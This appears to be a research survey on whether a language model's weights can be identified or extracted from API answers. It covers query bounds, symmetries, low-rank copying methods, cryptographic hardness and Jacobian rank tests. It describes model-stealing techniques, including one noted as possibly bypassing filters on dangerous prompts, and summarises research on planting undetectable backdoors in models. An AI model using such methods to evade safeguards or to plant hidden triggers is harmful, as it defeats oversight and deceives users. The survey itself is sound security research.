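Many language models have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*). Each sampled token therefore carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of information. Seven billion arbitrary 16-bit weights hold 112 billion bits, so an outsider who sees only sampled tokens needs at least 6.6 billion tokens to recover every weight exactly, whatever method they use.

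The table repeats this calculation for richer outputs, on the assumption that each score carries 16 bits.

| Output | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits from a model of width 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.7 million |
| 20 tokens with their log-probabilities | 660 | 170 million |
| One sampled token | 17 | 6.6 billion |

These minimums apply only to arbitrary weights. If 4 bits per weight were enough, 1.6 billion sampled tokens might suffice. But text is partly predictable, so a typical token gives the outsider much less than 17 bits. At 3 bits per token, the minimum for 16-bit weights rises to 37 billion tokens.

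Even billions of tokens are affordable. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so 6.6 billion tokens would cost $3,300 from Luna or $66,000 from Sol. The information limit alone therefore would not protect a model of this size, but nobody has a method that could recover the weights from so few sampled tokens.

In principle, shorter answers need not enlarge the fibre. If the provider samples from the model's full distribution and there is no hidden reasoning, unlimited sampled text determines exactly as much about the weights as unlimited log-probabilities do. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so an outsider who could repeat a prompt forever would learn all the probabilities, and from them all the logits up to a shared constant. But sampled text requires many more queries. Measuring a probability of 0.01 to within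 1 per cent of its value takes about a million samples, and measuring a probability of one in a million that precisely takes about 10 billion. A provider who excluded unlikely tokens before sampling would hide their probabilities completely, which could enlarge the fibre.

The 2024 attack on the final layer fails if customers see only 20 log-probabilities and cannot use a bias to bring other tokens into the list, as they could before that year's changes. Each prompt then supplies 20 numbers but introduces 4,096 unknowns, the entries of its hidden state. The attack has too few equations per prompt, although W may be as identifiable as before.

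The number of queries needed to recover a model's weights is a separate matter from the size of the fibre, the set of all weights that would give the same answers. The neuron with secret signs, for example, is identifiable but can take exponentially many queries to recover. To measure the fibre of a real transformer, researchers would have to count the independent ways that small changes to its weights alter its answers to prompts.

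### Tokens with unknown embeddings

An outsider who can choose the input vectors knows exactly how two inputs differ. For example, to isolate a head's value matrix, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* uses the normalized vectors q + 2w and q, where the attacker chooses both q and w. When a customer sends two tokens, the first block also receives two vectors, but the customer doesn't know either of them.

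A small model illustrates the effect of this ignorance. Suppose a single attention head sits directly above the embeddings, ignores position and returns one number for the last token, as in the model of Bhattamishra and colleagues. Each token has a value, the inner product of its embedding with the value vector v. The prompt "cat" returns the value of "cat", say 3, and the prompt "dog" returns 1. If "cat dog" returns 2.5, the head must put a weight of 0.75 on "cat" and 0.25 on "dog". When "dog" is the last token, the attention score of "cat" therefore exceeds that of "dog" by ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3.

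The outsider can repeat this for every pair of tokens. If two tokens have the same value, the outsider can find the missing score by adding a third token with a different value to the prompt. The result is a table of score differences and a list of values, which together predict the output for prompts of any length.

Yet the outsider cannot recover the embeddings, the score matrix S or the vector v. For any invertible matrix C, we can replace every embedding e with Ce, S with (C⁻¹)ᵀSC⁻¹ and v with (C⁻¹)ᵀv without changing any score or value. At a width of 4,096, this adds 16.8 million dimensions to the fibre. S and v were identifiable when the outsider could choose the input vectors, but restricting the inputs to tokens makes them unidentifiable. The outsider can still build a perfect copy.

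An outsider cannot read the attention head's output in a deployed model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 63 more sublayers lie between the first attention sublayer and the final hidden state. No one appears to have published a theorem or experiment that shows how to recover an attention or feedforward sublayer of a language model from token inputs and the outputs of an ordinary interface. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the setting of the 2024 attack as more challenging and realistic than their own. The lack of results for token inputs is weak evidence that recovery is impossible, because guarantees for attention are very recent even when the outsider can choose the input vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues knew of none before their January 2026 paper.

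A customer can make smaller changes to the vectors that enter the first feedforward sublayer with a long prompt than with a single token, though without knowing the size or direction of those changes. For example, if an attention head scores all positions equally, replacing one token in a prompt of 1,000 moves the head's average by a thousandth of the difference between two value vectors. Images might allow even smaller changes, because a customer can slightly alter a pixel's brightness, but models usually pass images through an encoder whose weights the customer doesn't know either.

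One theorem does cover token inputs, but its result concerns only the final hidden states. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models of the same width that give identical logits on every permitted prompt p, so that W′g′(p) = Wg(p). They assume that W and W′ have rank h and that the hidden states g(p) span all h dimensions. The two models' hidden states then differ only by a single invertible matrix, the same ambiguity that the singular value decomposition left in the 2024 attack.

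The theorem holds for any set of inputs, including a finite set of prompts, as long as the hidden states span the space. In an approximate version, nearly equal outputs imply nearly aligned hidden states. But Lee and Kondor treat everything below the final layer as an arbitrary function and allow the two models to have different architectures and weights. Their theorem does not address whether two transformers with the same architecture could agree on every prompt and still have different sublayers.

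### Different prompts, different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the weights are fixed, different prompts almost always give different final hidden states. "Injective" means that no two inputs have the same output. The inputs here are prompts, so the theorem is about identifying the prompt rather than the weights.

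The proof compares two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. For smooth activations such as GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. For example, if the prompts end in different tokens, a network that passes the last embedding through separates them. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore separate the prompts with probability one. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

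Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of training moving the weights into the exceptional set, where collisions occur, remains zero after any finite number of steps. This is because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend regions of weight space but, outside a set of measure zero, cannot flatten them. The guarantee does not extend to rounded weights or non-smooth activations, and anyone can force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. The researchers found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models.

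"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states at some layer. It tries possible first tokens until one gives the observed hidden state at the first position, then does the same for each later position in turn. For a prompt of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 trials, whereas there are 32,000¹⁰ possible prompts. The user must already have the model's weights to run these trials.

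Recovering weights is the opposite problem, in which the prompts are known and the weights are not. Outputs can determine the prompt without determining the weights, and the reverse is also possible. For example, if ab = 6, the function abx gives a different output for every x, but its outputs do not determine a and b. The function ax² gives the same output for x and −x, but one query at x = 1 determines a.

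The theorem guarantees that a customer's different prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state. But distinct hidden states can still give redundant equations for the weights, just as different outputs of abx give redundant equations for a and b.

### Copying the distribution without the weights

An outsider who wants a working copy can ignore the layers and learn the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Golowich and colleagues found a regularity that could help when they arranged a model's logits in a large matrix. Each row is a history, such as a prompt, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the next token. Each entry is the candidate's logit after the history followed by the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

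If every continuation were empty, the final layer would limit this matrix's rank to at most h, as in the 2024 attack. The final layer doesn't impose that limit on longer continuations, but Golowich and colleagues still found that matrices from a wide range of models were close to low-rank. They tested up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, and the approximation error hardly changed with the size of the matrix. This low-rank structure is absent at the start of training and appears early in pretraining.

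In a low-rank matrix, some rows are combinations of others, so an outsider can predict the answers to one prompt from the answers to others. Suppose the row for a target prompt equals twice the row for prompt A minus the row for prompt B. If, after some continuation, the logits for three candidate tokens are (1, 0, −1) following A and (0, 1, −1) following B, then they are (2, −1, −1) following the target. The outsider can therefore calculate that the first candidate has a probability of 91 per cent without sending the target prompt and the continuation together. Golowich and colleagues used such combinations to generate coherent continuations of a target prompt while querying the model only on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. They say this might get around filters that block dangerous prompts.

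A model with exact rank d is equivalent to a much simpler machine that keeps a list of d numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix that depends on the latest token, and computes the next logits as a linear function of the result. This machine has no attention or feedforward sublayers, so an outsider who reconstructed it could reproduce the model's behaviour without recovering any of the owner's weights.

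*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses the regularity to prove a learning guarantee. Its algorithm sends token sequences to the model and receives the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a low-rank matrix approximates the logits well enough, the algorithm produces a distribution over texts close to the model's own in polynomial time. It needs queries because even rank-2 models can encode noisy parities, which researchers widely believe are intractable to learn from random samples of text.

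The guarantee requires the approximation error to fall as 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is a sufficiently large constant, and real models do not yet meet this condition. In the open model OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024, and raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes only about 37 per cent of the error. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The rank-4,000 copy produced readable but odd text, including a baby bear who "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

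The algorithm in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) needs much weaker access. The outsider chooses the beginning of a text and receives a randomly sampled continuation, without scores. The paper assumes that the matrix of probabilities, rather than logits, has low rank, so that S numbers summarize everything about a beginning that affects what follows. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with S, the vocabulary size, the text length and the desired accuracy.

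For each length, the algorithm finds a small set of prefixes whose continuation probabilities can be combined to give those of any other prefix. It then generates text one token at a time, updating the coefficients after each token. Small errors in the coefficients would normally compound with every token. Liu and Moitra prevent this by repeatedly replacing the current estimate with the closest distribution that satisfies certain constraints. They use a measure of distance for which this replacement does not amplify errors.

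The class they cover includes every hidden Markov model, an older kind of language model in which an unseen state changes at random and emits words. Golowich and colleagues consider hidden Markov models too simple to generate meaningful language, and find much more structure in the logits of modern models than in the raw probabilities. The guarantee that works with sampled text therefore depends on an assumption that modern models probably violate. The guarantee based on the more realistic assumption requires full log-probabilities, which the interfaces described above do not return.

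Non-identifiable weights would not hinder either method, because neither tries to find the weights.

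## Networks whose weights are determined but cannot be found efficiently

The copying methods of Golowich and colleagues need regularities that let an outsider predict some of a model's answers from others. Cryptographers design functions so that no efficient algorithm can find such regularities, and a fairly small neural network can compute such a function. A few hundred answers determine the secret inside that network, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can recover the secret or even build a useful copy of the network.

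### A secret key inside a network

A pseudorandom function computes its output from an input and a secret key. If the key is random, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one whose outputs are each chosen by coin flip, even if the algorithm can query inputs of its choice.

In 1984 Leslie Valiant observed that no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function. Suppose an outsider has queried the function on a million 128-bit inputs and must predict its output on a new random input. If the outputs were coin flips, the prediction would be right half the time. An efficient learner that did noticeably better on the pseudorandom function would distinguish it from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness.

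The answers still determine the key. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each wrong key agrees with the right one on about half of all inputs. After 256 answers, the chance that any wrong key fits all of them is about 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. But trying all the keys would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. With Angluin's hidden strings, the outsider needed exponentially many queries to get enough information. Here a few hundred queries are enough, and the difficulty is computing the key from the answers.

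Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed a pseudorandom function simple enough to compute by hand. The key is a list of numbers, for example 2, 3, 5 and 7, in which each number after the first corresponds to one input bit. On the bits 101, the function multiplies the first number by those whose bits are 1, which gives 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. The output is 2⁴² modulo a prime, which is 6 if the prime is 23.

An outsider who queries 000, 100 and 001 sees the outputs 4, 18 and 8. Since 18 = 4³ and 8 = 4⁷ modulo 23, the output for 101 must be 4²¹, which is again 6. With such a small prime, the outsider can easily find the exponents 3 and 7 by trial, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such exponents for suitable primes with hundreds of digits. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that an outsider who knows g, gᵃ and gᵇ cannot even distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random power of g.

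### From circuits to networks with real inputs

Circuits of threshold gates can compute these functions in a few layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. When s inputs are 1, the gate's output is ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k), so a circuit with L layers of gates can be written as a ReLU network with L hidden layers. If the outsider knows how the owner sets the weights from the key, the answers that determine the key also determine the weights.

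The original hardness results concern circuits. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports Naor and Reingold's result that no polynomial-time method can learn circuits with five layers of majority gates if it is hard to factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4). This holds even if the learner can choose its queries and the copy only has to be accurate on uniformly random bit strings.

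Michael Kharitonov had obtained similar results in 1993. He also considered constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which can be learned in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time that grows slightly faster than any polynomial. He showed that, under a stronger assumption about factoring, no method can do much better, even with queries.

These theorems allow only bits as inputs, and real-valued inputs can be far more revealing. They exposed all the signs of the neuron with secret signs, for instance. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed this route by extending a construction of Daniely and Vardi. Their network rounds each real input to a bit and subtracts a penalty if any input is too close to zero to round reliably:

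output = ReLU(f(bits) − penalty),

where f is the pseudorandom function.

Suppose the penalty for an input is 1 up to a distance of 0.1 from zero and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 0.2. The input (0.7, −1.2, 0.15) rounds to 101 and has a penalty of 0.5, so the output is 0.5 if f(101) = 1 and 0 otherwise. If 0.15 becomes 0.05, the output is 0 in either case. A real-valued query therefore reveals no more than the bit f(101), which the outsider could have obtained by sending 101.

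This also defeats the attacks that recover a neuron's weights from its kinks. The outsider can find kinks in the output, but their positions depend only on the penalty, which is public, and on individual bits of f. The deeper neurons switch only where the penalty has already forced the output to zero, so their kinks don't appear in it.

Chen and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can achieve a mean squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs, even if it can query the network on any real vector. Their construction adds two hidden layers to a circuit that computes a pseudorandom function. Four layers of gates are enough to compute such a function based on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, so the theorem covers networks with six hidden layers.

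They have a separate result for two hidden layers, but it applies only to a learner who receives random examples. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) later gave stronger support for the claim that learning is hard at that depth.

| Result | What is hard to learn | Access and inputs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharitonov, 1993 | Constant-depth AND/OR/NOT circuits, much faster than quasi-polynomial time | Chosen bit strings, tested on uniform ones | Factoring random Blum integers takes sub-exponential time or longer |
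| Naor and Reingold | Majority circuits of depth 5 | Chosen bit strings, tested on uniform ones | Factoring Blum integers is hard |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks with 6 hidden layers | Chosen real vectors, tested on Gaussian ones | DDH |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks of some larger constant depth | Chosen real vectors, tested on Gaussian ones | Learning with errors |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU networks with 2 hidden layers | Random Gaussian examples | Learning with rounding |
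| Qian | ReLU networks with 2 hidden layers | Random examples from a uniform grid | Worst-case lattice problems |

These results all rule out an efficiently computable copy of any architecture. The obstacle is therefore stronger in one respect than the non-identifiability in Khilar's toy model, where weights could not be determined but the function could still be copied.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

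Learning with errors is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from random linear equations modulo q when each equation contains a small random error. It is as hard as certain worst-case problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Learning with rounding replaces the random error with deterministic rounding. For a modulus of practical size, earlier proofs derived the hardness of learning with rounding from lattice problems only when the number of examples was fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore had to assume this hardness directly for their two-hidden-layer result.

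In November 2026 Qian removed that gap with a modified rounding rule. The proof, checked by computer in the language Lean, covers any polynomial number of examples and holds even against quantum computers, provided the lattice problems are hard for them. Exhaustive search can still find the secret after the rounding, from a number of examples proportional to the secret's length.

Lattice assumptions have survived recent scrutiny. In late November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on them, with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice systems.

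DDH is in a weaker position because a large quantum computer would break it, along with factoring. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said the flaws do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The New York Times then reported a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026).

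DDH can be posed over elliptic curves or over powers modulo a prime, as in the example above, and a weakness in the elliptic-curve version need not carry over to the other. If DDH failed in every setting, it would no longer support the figure of six hidden layers, but the assumed hardness of learning with errors would still give the same conclusion for networks of some constant depth.

### Two models that no efficient questioner can tell apart

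A pseudorandom function is hard to predict on almost every input. A network can also behave normally on every input that an outsider could find and differently on others. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) build such networks from digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce efficiently but anyone can check with a public key.

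A malicious trainer plants the backdoor by adding a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check reads part of the input, such as the least significant digits of a loan amount, as a message and its signature. The network overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise returns it unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who can query both the original and the altered model cannot efficiently find any input on which the two differ.

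The two models are different functions, so they do not belong to the same fibre. An outsider who could try every input would eventually reach one with a valid signature and see the difference. But the answers an efficient outsider collects from the altered model will almost certainly match the original's. Any efficient extraction method will therefore produce the same copy in both cases, without the backdoor.

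The owner of the signing key can detect the missing check immediately by sending a signed input, whereas a difference in non-identifiable weights has no visible effect.

This guarantee is called black-box undetectability, because the outsider can query the models but not inspect them. Anyone who saw the weights might recognize the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct white-box backdoors, which are undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. They do this for one kind of model that uses random features, where the trainer runs the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting this would require solving a hard lattice problem. They give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. An outsider who extracted every weight of such a model would still not know whether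 it had a backdoor.

### What queries can recover in shallow networks

Queries are enough to efficiently copy any ReLU network with one hidden layer. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an algorithm whose number of queries and running time grow polynomially with the size of the network, the bounds on its weights and the inverse of the permitted error on Gaussian inputs. The algorithm works for any arrangement of the neurons.

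The algorithm produces a close copy because exact recovery can take arbitrarily many queries. Three ReLU neurons can combine into a function that is zero except for a small, narrow bump. If the bump is a millionth of a unit wide and could be anywhere in an interval of length one, finding it takes on the order of a million queries. Binary search does not help, because the function is zero on both sides of the bump, so a query that misses it does not show which side it is on. But a copy without the bump makes only a tiny error on average. The algorithm therefore replaces clusters of nearly identical neurons with a few representatives and fits their contributions by linear regression.

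Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, recover the function exactly but need the network to be in general position. Among other things, the kinks along certain lines must be far enough apart, and no two linear pieces on such a line may belong to the same linear function. The bump violates the second condition because it has the same flat function on either side.

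For a network with one hidden layer of any width, the method's number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of neurons. The method combines the linear errors from all the wrong signs into one term, so it avoids the search for neurons' signs that slowed earlier attacks.

In a network with two hidden layers, the first must have no more neurons than the network has inputs, and the second must respond to every change in the first. Most networks meet this last condition if their second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

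Almost every choice of weights satisfies general position. If the weights don't, adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to each one, where d is the number of inputs, makes them do so with overwhelming probability. For images with 784 pixels, that changes each weight by at most about 10⁻²³⁶. With changes this small, extraction is guaranteed to take polynomial time only if the outsider receives exact answers, because kinks could be so close together that distinguishing them takes hundreds of digits.

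Queries recover most networks with two hidden layers that satisfy the width conditions, and some networks with six hidden layers are hard to recover under DDH. The results leave a gap between these depths. Closing it is difficult because no one has built a pseudorandom function from a depth-three threshold circuit under widely believed assumptions, and whether one exists is an old open question in circuit complexity.

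### Transformers and prompts

A transformer that accepts only tokens can compute a pseudorandom function too. Suppose the prompt is a list of n bits and the hidden state is wide enough to hold them all. The first feedforward sublayer can copy the bit at position i into coordinate i. The next attention sublayer can average over all positions, which collects the bits at the last position, and each feedforward sublayer after that can compute one layer of threshold gates. If the model stores every bit together with its opposite, the vector's length stays constant, so normalization doesn't disrupt the computation. Five blocks are enough for the four-layer function based on DDH.

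If DDH holds, no efficient method can therefore learn every transformer of this kind from its answers to prompts, even with access to the full logits. This result is asymptotic and applies to models whose width grows with the prompt length, so it does not give the number of queries or operations needed to learn a model of fixed size.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) gives a different kind of bound, one that needs no cryptography, on how many answers it takes to prove that a copy is exact. The bound holds for any transformer that reads n bits, provided the possible alternatives may have one extra attention head and six extra coordinates in the hidden state. The extra head can recognize one particular input pattern and override the answer there. Each answer rules out at most one of the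 2ⁿ possible overrides, so proving exactness takes 2ⁿ answers, which is more than a billion for n = 30.

The transformers here use a simplified form of attention that averages the values at the highest-scoring positions. The bound also depends on requiring the copy to be nearly perfect. If the copy may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, such as 1 per cent, a suitable set of polynomially many answers is enough to certify it, although finding that set may be hard.

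*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) explains that models that generate intermediate steps but return only a final answer can be hard to learn from random examples, because those steps can carry out a cryptographic computation. The same models can be easy to learn when the steps are visible. A provider that hides its model's reasoning may therefore be withholding information that an efficient method would need.

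Recovery looks more feasible for a transformer with one block and one head. Bhattamishra and colleagues show how to extend their recovery of a single head to a simplified block with a ReLU layer, if a method exists for learning that layer from queries.

### Worst cases and trained weights

The hardness theorems concern the worst case, so a trained language model might still be easy to learn. Training is an efficient algorithm that learns from examples, so it could not have learned a pseudorandom function from its outputs without knowing the key. The regularities that Golowich and colleagues found in the logits of trained models also suggest that these models are far from pseudorandom. But neither point proves that an outsider could copy a model efficiently. The owner trained it with particular data, secret random starting weights and an enormous computing budget, and could have deliberately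 added a keyed function.

Results for random weights give some support to the optimistic view. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn typical random networks of constant depth to any fixed accuracy, even from random examples, because low-degree polynomials approximate these networks well. The guarantee does not cover exact recovery, and it applies to networks with random weights, as they are before training.

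Other results suggest that hardness extends beyond a few contrived networks. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows that, under various natural distributions of weights, most networks are hard to learn if the learner must handle any distribution of inputs. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) finds that random networks whose neurons output only a sign become exponentially harder to learn as depth increases.

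Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are hard to learn only when their weights are finely tuned. They let an adversary choose a network, then added random noise to all its weights. Learning remains hard for ReLU networks with three non-linear layers and Gaussian inputs, assuming that a certain simple type of pseudorandom generator exists.

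All four results concern random examples, so they give little evidence about an outsider who chooses the inputs. Daniely and Granot could recover most networks of nearly the same depth with queries, which suggests that choosing inputs makes a large difference. Daniely and colleagues point out that earlier hardness results, including the one for queries, do not cover noisy weights. Noise could well weaken Chen and colleagues' construction, which relies on pairs of ReLUs cancelling exactly. If they cancelled imperfectly, traces of the deeper neurons would reach the output, though an interface that rounds its scores might hide those traces.

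Some trained transformers show the rare, scattered errors that make exact copies hard to certify. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to recognize whether a binary addition was correct, 150 for each of three number lengths. All of them passed extensive checks without an error, but on a larger test set, 1 of the models for 8-bit numbers, 10 of those for 10-bit numbers and 44 of those for 12-bit numbers made mistakes.

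No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models failed on the same test question, so it would take ten well-chosen questions to expose them all. Someone sampling at random would need about 3.01 million of the 3.15 million test questions for a 95 per cent chance of exposing them all. The typical faulty model of this size made only five mistakes in the whole test set, so for most purposes it would be as good as an exact copy.

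## What an impossibility theorem would have to state and prove

The impossibility theorem that Khilar leaves open is easy to state in a form that is true but uninformative, so much of the difficulty is in choosing which claim to prove.

### The specification

The theorem has to specify the architecture, including the depth, width and numbers of heads and neurons. If it leaves the width open, every model is non-identifiable, because adding pairs of neurons that cancel each other changes the weights but not the outputs. The theorem also has to specify which prompts the outsider may send and what the interface returns.

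The choice of target matters just as much. Known symmetries already make the theorem true if the target is the raw weights, and it is false by definition if the target is the function on the permitted prompts. The remaining candidates are the effective parameters or some property of them. Konda points out that an outsider can infer a property from the function only if the property is constant on every fibre. The phrase "attention weights" is especially risky here because it can mean either the trained matrices or the weights that a head assigns to tokens for one input. Konda cites work by Brunner and colleagues on the second kind. With 1,000 tokens and values of width 128, many sets of these token weights produce the same average, but this doesn't make the trained matrices ambiguous.

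The theorem must also hold for almost all weight settings, or at least for an open set that contains trained models, because an ambiguity that affects only a set of measure zero would not protect anyone.

Finally, the theorem must show that the fibres are larger than the known symmetries alone would make them. Shahverdi and colleagues call a weight setting identifiable if every other setting with the same function can be obtained from it by exactly one choice of transformations, each applied to a layer's output and undone in the next layer. They expect exceptions when the weights come from a smaller network embedded in the architecture, for instance because some neurons are inactive or duplicated. A useful impossibility theorem must prove that extra freedom exists outside these exceptions.

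For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the symmetries described so far add up as follows if the outsider sees all the probabilities.

| Known symmetry | Free dimensions |
|---|---|
| Rotation of all hidden states | 8,386,560 |
| Change of basis between values and outputs in each head | 16,777,216 |
| Rotations and rescalings between queries and keys | 131,072 |
| Scale of each SwiGLU neuron | 352,256 |
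| Normalization gains | 266,240 |
| Shift common to all logits | 4,096 |
| Total | 25,917,440 |

The total is about 0.4 per cent of the model's weights. We would therefore learn nothing new from a theorem showing that a fibre has 20 million dimensions.

The matching recovery result shows what the outsider can still learn, such as the product ab in the model f(x) = abx. Without it, we wouldn't know whether the outsider could learn almost everything or almost nothing.

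### Counting directions with the Jacobian

The main tool for measuring a fibre is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output (row) with respect to each weight (column). Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the weights affect the outputs.

For f(x) = abx, the row for input x is (bx, ax). The rows for any two inputs are proportional, so the rank is 1 however many inputs the outsider tries, unless a and b are both zero. Increasing a by a small percentage and reducing b by the same percentage leaves every output unchanged to first order. With two weights and a rank of 1, the fibre has one dimension, which matches the curve of pairs (a, b) with the same product.

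For f(x) = a·tanh(bx), the row is (tanh(bx), ax/cosh²(bx)). At a = b = 1, the inputs 1 and 2 give

(0.762, 0.420) and (0.964, 0.141).

These rows are not proportional, so the rank is 2, and any small change to the weights changes at least one output. Any two non-zero inputs with different absolute values give rank 2 if a and b are non-zero. Inputs of 1 and −1 do not give rank 2, because tanh is odd and the second output is the first with the opposite sign.

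The weights (−1, −1) give the same function as (1, 1), but the two settings are too far apart for the Jacobian to show this. No other weights give this function, because the ratio f(2)/f(1) equals 2/(1 + tanh²b), which determines b up to sign, and f(1) then determines a. The fibre therefore consists of two isolated points.

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved a general version of this test for models whose parameters determine a probability distribution. Under weak regularity conditions, the parameters are locally identifiable (no other setting nearby gives the same distribution) exactly when the information matrix is invertible. If the outputs carry independent Gaussian noise of variance τ², this matrix is JᵀJ/τ², where J is the Jacobian, so it is invertible when the rank of J equals the number of weights.

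The same theory applies to sampled text. For one sampled token, the information matrix is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where p lists the token probabilities and J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. If all the probabilities are positive, the middle factor removes only changes that shift every logit equally, so sampling makes no other logit changes undetectable.

A transformer's raw weights can never pass Rothenberg's test, because its symmetries always let the weights change in some directions without changing the output. It is more useful to compare the rank of J with the number of weights minus the dimensions of the known symmetries. For LLaMA, the theorem would have to show that the rank stays below that difference for every collection of permitted prompts.

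### When a low rank proves that a fibre exists

A low rank at one weight setting does not prove that the weights there are non-identifiable. The function f(x) = a³x has derivative 3a²x with respect to a, so the rank is 0 at a = 0. Yet the outsider can find any a, including 0, by taking the cube root of f(1).

The rank must be constant throughout a neighbourhood. If a model has K weights and the rank is r at every nearby setting, the nearby settings with the same outputs form a smooth surface of K − r dimensions. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) uses this fact, the constant-rank theorem, to describe the ambiguity in a model of choice. For a³x, the rank is 0 at a = 0 but 1 everywhere else, so the theorem doesn't apply at a = 0. *The Identification Problem for Linear Rational Expectations Models* (2019) makes the same point about economic models, where a deficient rank doesn't establish non-identifiability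 unless the rank is constant.

Full rank needs no such condition. If the rank equals the number of weights at one point, it has the same value at all nearby points, and the weights are locally identifiable.

For many transformers, calculating the rank at one weight setting can establish it for almost all settings. With softmax, RMSNorm and a smooth activation such as GELU or SiLU, the logits are analytic functions of the weights. The rank depends on determinants that are then also analytic, so each is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The rank is therefore at its maximum for almost all weight settings. *Generic local identifiability for ODE inverse problems from discrete observations* (2024) proves a result of this form for differential equations, where full rank at a single point is equivalent to local identifiability almost everywhere.

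A single counterexample can therefore refute a claim about almost all weights. Suppose a theorem asserted that almost every GELU transformer of a certain size has a fibre with more dimensions than the known symmetries. The theorem would be false if the rank at even one weight setting equalled the number of weights minus the dimensions of the symmetries. Trained models would be unlikely exceptions, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that training from random weights has probability zero of landing in any given set of measure zero, at least before rounding.

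Numerical calculations are much better at establishing a high rank than a low one. A computer returns approximate singular values, and the researcher must choose a cutoff below which they count as zero. In Konda's three-layer attention network, a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ of the largest value missed 12 of the 52 directions. At one of the settings tested, it missed them even with 120-digit arithmetic, because the smallest nonzero singular value was 7.6 × 10⁻²⁸. Extra digits help only if the researcher also lowers the cutoff, and falling below a positive cutoff doesn't prove that a value is exactly zero. Proving a low rank requires an algebraic argument, such as an explicit family of weights that gives the same outputs.

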